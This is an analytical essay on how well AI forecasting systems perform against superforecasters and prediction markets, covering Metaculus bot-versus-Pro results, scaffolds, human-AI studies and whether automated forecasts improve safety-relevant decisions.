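In the 2024 Berkeley backtest, Halawi and colleagues' system was 0.030 worse than the crowd, while Cassi's system was 0.022 better than the market on live questions. The two tests used different questions and Cassi's system could see a market price, so the difference between the results is not an exact measure of progress.

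The superforecasters also had the market prices. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Supplying the prices therefore did not give the models an advantage, but it does make the result less informative about forecasting without them. Most questions that governments and companies care about have no market price.

When Dominus asked about the scoring, the institute replied that systems on the main leaderboard can use tools to look things up, so the price on the due date is the right standard for them. It had also disclosed in its original paper that seeing the price is an advantage, and it publishes a separate ranking of models that forecast without it. Dominus accepts all this and directs the criticism at people who quote the scores without that context. Dominus recommends drawing a line on the leaderboard at the copier's score, which would take the institute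 almost no effort.

The Financial Times ran a small backtest on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI system matched the market, and its explanations cited market trackers as a main source. Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s, a difference of less than 0.01 in Brier score. The Federal Reserve sets rates eight times a year, so the backtest covers perhaps fourteen decisions, too few to establish who is better.

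### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus avoids several of these problems by having people and bots forecast the same questions at about the same time. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a programme that combines a leaderboard of models that all use one prompt, tournaments in which developers enter their own bots for $175,000 a year in prizes, and human baselines. The most relevant baseline here is a team of ten Metaculus Pro Forecasters.

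In the January to April 2026 season covered by Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, a new question appeared every two hours and closed after 90 minutes. Bots answered 297 scored questions on subjects such as Tesla's deliveries and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. A random third of these also went to the Pros, who had three days for each and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes of the three days and could not see what the Pros had said, but they could have looked up betting odds on similar questions elsewhere.

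To form a bot team, Metaculus ranks the bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer and takes the top ten. Choosing them on the shared questions would have favoured bots that had been lucky on exactly those questions. On a yes/no question each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bots' head-to-head score is then

100 × ln(p_bots / p_Pros),

where each *p* is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. Suppose the Pros say 80% and the bots 70%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.70/0.80) = −13.4. If it does not, the teams gave the actual outcome 20% and 30%, and the bots score 100 × ln(0.30/0.20) = +40.5. Should the Pros be right that the chance is 80%, the bots can expect an average of −2.6. Equal accuracy gives zero.

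| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significant (p = 0.935) |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability, in relative terms, than the Pros did. By spring 2026 the shortfall was about 1%. The latest figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1. The change from spring to summer could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

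The bots' scores got worse during the first half of 2025, when models were improving quickly. Metaculus had found no clear trend in the first four seasons, and later suggested that the bots' true level might have been around −15 throughout, which the intervals are wide enough to allow. Metaculus did not compare the bots with Pros again between mid-2025 and January 2026, so the series cannot show whether the bots improved gradually over those months or all at once. In July 2026 Good Judgment was still citing Metaculus's reports that the Pros led "by a large margin", which had been true when Metaculus last compared them.

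The intervals also became much narrower, although the number of questions hardly changed (93 in spring 2025, 99 in spring 2026). Scores on individual questions typically varied by about 18 points around the average in spring 2026, down from about 42, so the two teams' forecasts had evidently become more similar. The Pros still had the better score on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were bigger. This pattern would appear if the Pros were usually a little more confident, gaining slightly on most questions and losing heavily on the few where events surprised them. If so, the bots still hedge slightly, though less than the 2024 Berkeley system, whose hedging hurt its scores.

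The Pros' individual results looked stronger than their team result. Nine of the ten ranked above every bot in spring 2026, and four did in the summer. But the Pros could read one another's forecasts, so each benefited from the group's thinking and their results were not independent, which makes the comparison between teams fairer.

### What about a hundred questions can show

The Pros have come out ahead in all six seasons, but the last two gaps are too small for the test to distinguish from zero. The spring interval runs from a bot lead of more than two points to a Pro lead of nearly five. With scores varying by 18 points per question, a true gap of 1.25 points would become statistically significant only after about 800 questions. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take nearly three years, during which the bots and the models they use would change many times.

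Small samples also make it risky to break the results down by question type. In spring 2026 the bots beat the Pros by 3.5 points on 27 numerical questions and lost by 5.0 points on 9 multiple-choice questions. Metaculus advises giving these differences little weight.

Live tests are slow as well. The spring tournament's questions closed in April, the last of them resolved in May, and Metaculus published its analysis in September. To get answers even this quickly, Metaculus has to ask about events a few weeks or months away, so the results are little evidence of how accurate forecasts for 2030 would be.

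ForecastBench includes questions with distant deadlines, so its scores are subject to a form of the logical leakage that Paleka and colleagues found in backtests. Two years after the superforecasters gave their forecasts, only 57 of their 90 market questions had resolved, and questions with distant deadlines that resolve early usually resolve as Yes. This doesn't reveal any answers to forecasters, but it can worsen the scores of those who correctly judged an event unlikely. The distortion will shrink as the remaining questions resolve.

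Live tests rule out leaked answers, which were a concern with the 2024 results. They don't show how much a system relied on human forecasters, and luck can affect their results as much as those of a backtest of the same size.

### The model or the program around it

The Berkeley researchers spent most of their effort on the scaffold, the program that searches for information, prompts the model and combines forecasts. Metaculus can partly separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, because its staff run 65 bots that differ mainly in the underlying model. Each one searches for news, forecasts five times with the same prompt of about 30 lines, and submits a combination of the five.

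For a long time these plain bots did very well. One built on GPT-4o came 4th in the July–September 2024 tournament, and later ones built on OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 came 6th, 1st and 2nd. Most elaborate systems ranked below a good model with a short prompt. This fits the 2024 Berkeley ablations, in which prompts and ensembling produced small gains.

The plain bots then slipped, with the best finishing 14th of 134 in fall 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026, both about a tenth of the way down the ranking. Metaculus concludes that language models have become better at using a scaffold. It made a similar point in its *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* after the fall 2025 season, writing that once everyone uses a leading model, the choices around it make a much larger difference.

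In spring 2026 Metaculus scored its plain bots against one another. The bot running o3, a model from April 2025, averaged 8.5 points, and the one running the newer GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort averaged 8.6. Newer models thus gained little within a simple scaffold, but over roughly the same period the best bots closed nearly the whole gap to the Pros. Something other than swapping in a newer model must have helped them.

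But it is hard to rule out that newer models, rather than better scaffolds, explain the difference. Metaculus kept its own bots fixed all season, while outside developers could switch to a newer model at any time. In its survey after the spring season, nine of the ten best-placed respondents reported using GPT-5.4. Of the 33 features in the survey, use of that model had the highest correlation with a bot's score, at 0.42, but no feature was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The developers with the best scaffolds also tend to use the newest models, so the survey can't separate the effect of a good scaffold from that of a new model.

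Reasoning effort has a clearer effect. Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. GPT-5.1 averaged 4.6 points at the standard setting and 11.3 at the high one.

The evidence on search is mixed. News accounted for most of the gain in the 2024 Berkeley system, but Metaculus found no clear winner when it tested DeepSeek-R1 with eleven search set-ups. The best, from Perplexity, averaged 3.5 points, and AskNews averaged 3.2. The model scored higher with AskNews than with no research, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Because the differences were so noisy, the experiment is weak evidence against search, and bot makers still name the quality of their research as a bottleneck.

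The best systems now do far more research than Berkeley's did in 2024, when each forecast relied on 15 short summaries. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring tournament, runs several research processes in parallel and takes screenshots of the web pages that will decide a question. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes an agent from the forecasting company Preseen that read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian electoral board's documents and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, thinks research is AI's main advantage, since a model can do in half an hour what would take a person a week. The same agents still fail to read some web pages that people can open easily.

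Combining bots helps only up to a point. Against the Pros in spring 2026, the best single bot scored −4.5, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots, most of them weaker than the top ten, scored −12.1, while the top ten scored −0.26. One developer added xAI's Grok to an ensemble because its forecasts were less correlated with the others'. The resulting bot came 11th, the highest place for any bot with public code.

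Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. If so, a scaffold gives a model only a temporary advantage, until newer models catch up. The lead still appeared substantial on ForecastBench in autumn 2026, when the best specialised systems scored 68.8 and untuned models scored a little over 61. Some of the difference probably comes from the specialised systems' ability to look up information, including current market prices.

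### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions that anyone may enter. It is a looser test than the Pro comparison because total scores reward people who answer every question. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's plain bots, running Claude 4.5 Sonnet, came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3%. Among only the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, it was also 33rd, a little below the middle.

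Specialised systems did better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that people took the first two places that spring and Preseen's AI took third. Bots were doing better in the summer contest. On August 20, before the contest ended, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of two people with 621 and 588. Bots from Cassi and from the forecasting company Mantic came next, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, now considered them close, but compared these tournaments to exhibition matches. Luck matters a lot over fifty questions, and the more bots enter, the more likely one of them gets lucky.

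By November, Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was ready to say that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and The Economist's September report on the Metaculus Cup. No bot team has yet outscored the Metaculus Pros over a season, which is a reason for some caution about "beat". The fall 2026 Cup runs until January 1, 2027.

Alexander makes an exception for forecasts about AI, where the best people and systems have repeatedly expected slower progress than occurred. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Alexander counts that forecast among the underestimates. A single miss like this proves little, since a 5% event should happen one time in twenty, but Alexander describes misses in the same direction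 every year.

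## Whether automated forecasts make decisions safer

Several of the researchers behind the Berkeley systems hoped that better forecasts would help governments and companies avoid dangerous mistakes, including in handling AI. The tests so far, however, have scored forecasts that nobody had to act on.

### The safety argument

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, started from nuclear weapons. These are a dependable technology, yet they became especially unsafe during the Cold War, when misunderstanding and political turbulence led to several close calls. AI systems could likewise work as designed and still cause a disaster if the institutions in charge of them decide badly in a crisis. The rest of the argument has four steps:

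1. Institutions that face fast-moving risks decide badly partly because they lack good forecasts.
2. Human forecasters are too scarce, slow and expensive to cover most of the questions that matter.
3. Machine-learning systems could forecast cheaply and quickly on many subjects, and perhaps more accurately than people.
4. Decision-makers who have such forecasts will use them and decide better.

Hendrycks and colleagues called the approach speculative. Two of the four authors, Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt, later built forecasters. Both worked on Autocast, and Hendrycks also worked on FiveThirtyNine and Steinhardt on the 2024 Berkeley system.

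In an appendix on existential risk from AI, Zou and colleagues wrote that they expected AI to reshape society quickly. They thought forecasts could resolve some of the factual disputes behind policy and help leaders avoid moments that might set off a large war, which would also speed up the use of AI in weapons. Halawi and colleagues claimed only that cheap and timely forecasts could inform institutional decisions. Phan and colleagues wanted forecasting bots in chatbots and next to news stories and social media posts, so that someone reading about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, would also see the probability that it would become law. They hoped that people in polarised arguments would accept a bot as a neutral third party.

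### Whether missing forecasts cause bad decisions

The Cold War is an imperfect example of institutions that lacked forecasts. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles in flight, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. He needed to know what was happening at that minute, which no search of the news could have told him. Thinking like a forecaster did help, because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than a handful of missiles.

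A better forecast is also useful only if it changes what someone does. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million. On average, it is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 1/20, or 5%. If the true chance is 8%, an adviser who forecasts 38% would correctly recommend the precaution, while one who forecasts 2% would wrongly advise against it. But the Brier score favors the 2% forecast, whose error adds (0.08 − 0.02)² = 0.0036 to the expected score, against 0.09 for the 38% forecast. Hedging causes the opposite mistake. If the true chance is 1%, a forecast of 20% would lead the client to pay $1 million for a precaution worth $200,000 on average.

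Average accuracy is therefore only a rough guide to how much a forecaster would help with a particular decision. It is a better guide to the forecaster's value across many decisions with different thresholds, because larger errors are more likely to put a forecast on the wrong side of a threshold.

### Cost and coverage

Human forecasts are expensive and, according to the *ForecastBench* (2024) paper, open to human bias. Astral Codex Ten reports that a team of superforecasters can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. In July 2026 its author, Scott Alexander, asked FutureSearch's system for the chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, and gave an estimate of 7%, citing 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the question.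 Their agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong in the same way, and nobody will know before 2040.

Phan and colleagues claimed in 2024 that forecasting bots were far cheaper than prediction markets and similarly accurate. Halawi's re-test of their bot cast doubt on the accuracy claim, but by late 2026 the best systems roughly matched superforecasters on short-range questions.

Astral Codex Ten quotes a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error is unavoidable. If they are right, AI will help decision-makers mostly by answering questions that nobody would have paid a human to forecast, and less by improving existing forecasts. That could still be a large benefit, since most government decisions involve no explicit forecast.

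### People with an AI adviser

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested whether an AI assistant makes ordinary people better forecasters. On November 21, 2023, they asked 1,152 people, recruited online, to predict six numbers for the end of December, such as the dollar's value in rubles. Everyone had to use a chatbot at least once. The researchers excluded 161 people who failed an attention check or never used the chatbot, leaving 991 in three groups.

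One group used GPT-4 Turbo instructed to act as a superforecaster, start from base rates, and state its uncertainty. A second group used the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group used DaVinci-003, an older and much weaker OpenAI model, instructed to give no forecasts. GPT-4 Turbo had no internet access and its training data ended in April 2023, so it could offer general knowledge and reasoning but no recent news.

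The researchers measured each forecast's error as its distance from the true number. To make the six questions comparable, they divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on the same question. They also limited the effect of extreme answers.

| Question | Control group | Superforecasting assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
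| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin network's hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in operation | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted in December | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar-ruble exchange rate | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average error (lower is better) | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The superforecasting assistant cut users' average error by 24% and the biased assistant cut it by 28%, a difference that was not significant. Each group of users did better than the other on three of the six questions. This is surprising because the biased assistant gave much worse forecasts when the researchers asked it directly. It overestimated all six numbers, by 13% to 471%, and the other assistant was closer every time.

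Much of the tie comes from one question about the Bitcoin network's hash rate, a measure of its computing power. Many participants seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price. The median answer from people with the biased assistant was about 100,000 times higher than the others' and closer to the truth. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

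The results suggest that people benefited partly from discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model. A simpler explanation is that the assistants gave people a sense of scale. Few people know how many aircraft are in the air or how many AI papers appear in a month, and even a poor estimate can rule out a wild guess. If that is the main reason, the benefit would be smaller for officials who already know their subject. The study did not find that the assistants helped less skilled participants more, but it measured skill with only three short questions.

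The biased assistant's effect on the crowd is more worrying. With the hash-rate question excluded, the median forecast's average error on the other five questions was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.28 with the biased one. A median already limits the effect of wild guesses, so the biased assistant could do little to help by reducing them, and it pushed many people's answers too high together. Individuals can therefore become more accurate while their combined forecast becomes less accurate. This result also depends on the exclusion, because the biased assistant's group had the best median when all six questions were included.

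Every group in the study had a chatbot, so the gain of 24 to 28% is the advantage of a strong model over a weak one that refuses to forecast. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant could make people forecast worse than they would alone, though they think this unlikely. The participants had no decisions to make, so the study supports the claim that AI advice can improve forecasts but did not test what people do with them.

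Schoenegger and colleagues thought the benefit of combining people and AI would probably grow as models improved, but could be temporary if forecasting went the same way as chess. By their account, a human partner could help a chess computer win from about 1994 to 2004, after which computers were much stronger than people. Forecasting may now be at a similar stage.

### Whether institutions act on forecasts

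Zou and colleagues, Halawi and colleagues and the ForecastBench paper all cite the Covid-19 lockdowns of 2020 as an example of forecasts changing policy. The forecasts governments acted on came from epidemiological simulations, which let researchers compare the spread of the virus under different policies. The example is weaker support for judgmental forecasts, which usually give one probability for one event.

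Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that only a few institutions use superforecasters, for a few very important questions, and that it makes the news when they do, as when Google DeepMind used them to predict risks from one of its models. Few use them partly because of cost, most of which AI removes, and partly because of a lack of trust. Alexander doubts that AI forecasts will change many policies, because governments already keep policies that no honest expert supports, and clever people repeat claims online that a chatbot could correct in a moment. But people may accept an exact figure such as 11% more readily from a machine than from a person, and a run of good forecasts could build trust over many years.

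FutureSearch's system gave a 1% chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, verified by cryptographic monitoring of data centers, and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement has put a great deal of money into the idea, decided that the question was outside what these systems are good at. He may be right, but users can say the same of any forecast they don't like. A funder also needs a different kind of forecast, of how much the money would raise the chance of a treaty. If it would raise that chance enough, a very valuable treaty can be worth funding even at 1%.

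### If a policy is adopted, what follows?

Someone choosing a policy needs to compare what would happen with and without it. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander distinguishes conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a bad economy if the Democrats win an election, from causal forecasts, such as whether a Democratic win would make the economy worse.

A conditional forecast can differ a lot from the effect of the event it is conditioned on. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election, and the Democrats win 80% of the time if it is weak and 40% if it is strong. Whoever wins, the next year's economy is bad 60% of the time if it was weak before the election and 20% if it was strong. The election result then has no effect on the economy. But a perfectly accurate conditional forecast gives a 47% chance of a bad economy after a Democratic win and 30% after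 a Republican win, because the Democrats win more often when the economy is already weak.

To get the causal answer, a forecaster works out the chance for each starting condition *z* and weights it by how common that condition is overall:

P(bad economy if the Democrats are made to win) = Σ P(bad economy | Democrats win, z) × P(z)

Here that is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 40%, and the Republican figure is the same, so the false effect disappears. Alexander says an AI system could do this for many background conditions at once. Ten yes/no conditions make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to forecast. The method still fails if the forecaster leaves out a condition that matters. At least one company tries something like it, according to Alexander, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

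AI systems have struggled even with ordinary conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested the systems available in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand the idea. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI systems still trailed the best superforecasters at this, but expected gradual improvement. The institute is working on a new test. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts to customers.

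Scoring these forecasts is difficult because only one of the two futures happens. If the condition never occurs, the forecast cannot be scored at all. If it does occur, the outcome still does not reveal what would have happened otherwise. Researchers have tried three ways around this:

- The Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, which reveals both futures. The open question is whether a model's weakness at causal questions in a game carries over to the real world.
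- *No Note Is an Island* (2026) used five policy changes affecting fact-checking notes on Weibo, a Chinese social network. A statistical model, fitted to data from before each change, estimated what users would have done without it. Language models and twelve people familiar with the notes then predicted whether each of four measures would rise, fall or stay within 20% of that estimate, over two periods. This makes 40 questions, but they share five events, so they contain much less independent information than 40 separate policies would. The correct answers are also estimates.
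- *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) asked models what would have happened to an outcome if a government had not adopted a policy, and found that their reasoning varied with how intuitive the case was. Since these policies are in the past, a model may have read about their effects in training, a form of the temporal leakage that affects backtests.

None of these tests yet shows that an official could rely on an AI system to choose between two new policies.

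### Rare and distant events

The disasters in the safety argument are rare and may be decades away, while tests mostly cover more common events in the nearer future. Good Judgment points out that the resolved questions on ForecastBench lean towards the shortest time spans.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard that applies AI forecasting to such events. Every week, several leading models search the web and estimate the chances of catastrophes from AI, biological threats and cyberattacks. The institute built it because existing estimates vary wildly. It cites a 25% chance of human extinction within decades from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and experts' 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. According to the institute's project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models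 also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. These are conditional forecasts, with the problem described above. For example, AI might advance slowly because an accident had already led governments to restrict it, and the risk in that future would differ for reasons other than speed.

Good results on ForecastBench are weak evidence that a system's probabilities for rare disasters are accurate. If an event has a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 0% has an expected Brier score only 0.0001 worse than one who says 1%. The gap between the 2024 Berkeley system and the crowd was 300 times larger. A forecaster could therefore assign 0% to every rare disaster and still score very well. Zou and colleagues raised this objection to their own work, citing Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock, who wrote in 2013 that nobody had worked out how to run a forecasting tournament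 for probabilities from a tiny fraction of 1% up to 1%.

Zou and colleagues also thought that forecasting tournaments miss the most useful information. They refine estimates for risks that people have already noticed, typically with chances between 5% and 95%. Finding a danger that everyone had ignored, and learning that its chance might be 10% rather than one in ten million, would be far more useful. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed a second kind of tool in 2021, one that suggests overlooked risks, similar past cases and alternative plans. The Berkeley systems do a little of this when they write sub-questions, but researchers score only the final probability.

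Better models alone might not solve the problem. PulseAugur's *More capable LLMs make worse forecasts on specific risk-heavy tasks*, a machine-written summary of a research paper, reports that more capable models gave worse forecasts where growth was explosive or conditions changed suddenly, as in simulated epidemics. This brief summary is weak evidence, and the only model it names, Llama-3.1, dates from 2024. If the finding holds for newer models, greater capability could worsen forecasts of the events that matter most for safety.

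Alexander argues that forecasts about AI would be especially useful because people who work on AI safety already take forecasts seriously and could use them in grants and policy proposals, but also notes that top forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, writes that some people have predicted AI's technical progress well, often by extending trends, while their political and cultural predictions mostly failed. Nardo thinks politics, geopolitics and the economy will increasingly decide how AI develops. Existing systems have answered many short-range political questions, but there is little evidence on whether they can predict how governments will respond to a new technology over several years.

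### Relying on the forecast

An accurate system can still lead to worse decisions if people misread it. Zou and colleagues worried that officials would treat a 3% risk as no risk, or that a forecast would increase their confidence more than their knowledge. The second problem is a form of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. People may also take more risks when they feel protected, or wait for a better forecast when acting early would have been cheaper. Phan and colleagues thought a better interface could reduce automation bias. An interface might, for example, show the loss alongside the probability, so that people don't dismiss a 3% chance of a very large loss. Users of the biased chatbot in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment had no obvious way to know that its instructions were bad, which suggests that the concern is reasonable.

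Acting on forecasts also makes them harder to score. Suppose a system gives a 60% chance of war, diplomats respond, and no war follows. The forecast may have helped prevent the war, but it scores 0.36, worse than a 50% forecast would. A widely read forecast that a bank will fail could instead set off the withdrawals that ruin it, and would then score well. Phan and colleagues list self-fulfilling prophecies among their bot's limitations. The backtests avoided this problem because the forecasts were made after the events, so their results may not carry over to a system that leaders consult every day.

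Harford raises a different concern, that people lose the benefits of doing the forecasting themselves. Planning exercises bring experts and decision-makers together to think about possible futures, and research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. An official who receives a number from a machine gets neither benefit. A chatbot that discusses the question, as in the 2023 experiment, might preserve some of these benefits, but that study measured only accuracy.

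### Misuse and general capability

Accurate forecasts help anyone who has them. Traders were among the first to profit. Astral Codex Ten reports that the founder of one AI forecasting company turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. An aggressive government could use the same tools to estimate whether other countries would defend a neighbor it attacked. Harford, who quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz on the link between prediction and control, is uneasy that some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems.

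In a 2021 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues expected forecasts to reduce accidental escalation by correcting misperceptions. That is a good argument for wars that start by mistake, but a government might also learn from a forecast that an attack it had thought too risky would probably succeed. Making forecasts public reduces this danger somewhat, because rivals get the same information. They advised cybersecurity researchers to focus on clearly defensive techniques, but set no such condition for forecasting.

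The other objection is that forecasting research could speed up AI progress, and with it the risks that the work was supposed to reduce. Zou and colleagues acknowledged this concern, quoting the AI researcher Yann LeCun's remark that "prediction is the essence of intelligence". They replied that forecasting seems to be a fairly specific skill, since IQ predicts it only moderately in people and hardly at all at the extremes. They advised researchers to build better forecasting programs around models instead of making the models more capable. They added that safety researchers should stop working on forecasting if this approach still advanced general capabilities.

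Later results support the advice more than they support the comparison with IQ. Models improved at forecasting as they improved at other things, so in AI the skill does not look very separate from general ability. But it seems to have been mostly general improvements that helped forecasting, rather than the reverse. In the 2024 Berkeley tests, a newer version of GPT-4 improved forecasts about as much as fine-tuning did. Halawi and colleagues suggested a step closer to general training, in which a model would repeatedly learn from its own best forecasts and write new ones until the training questions ran out. Still, forecasting contributed very little to models' overall improvement in these years.

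The same evidence reduces the benefit that safety researchers can claim for building specialised forecasting systems. If ordinary models are only about six months behind, as Alexander estimates, building a better forecaster gives institutions good forecasts about six months sooner. Researchers could have a more lasting effect by doing work that ordinary model progress does not provide, such as testing conditional forecasts and running trials with real decision-makers.
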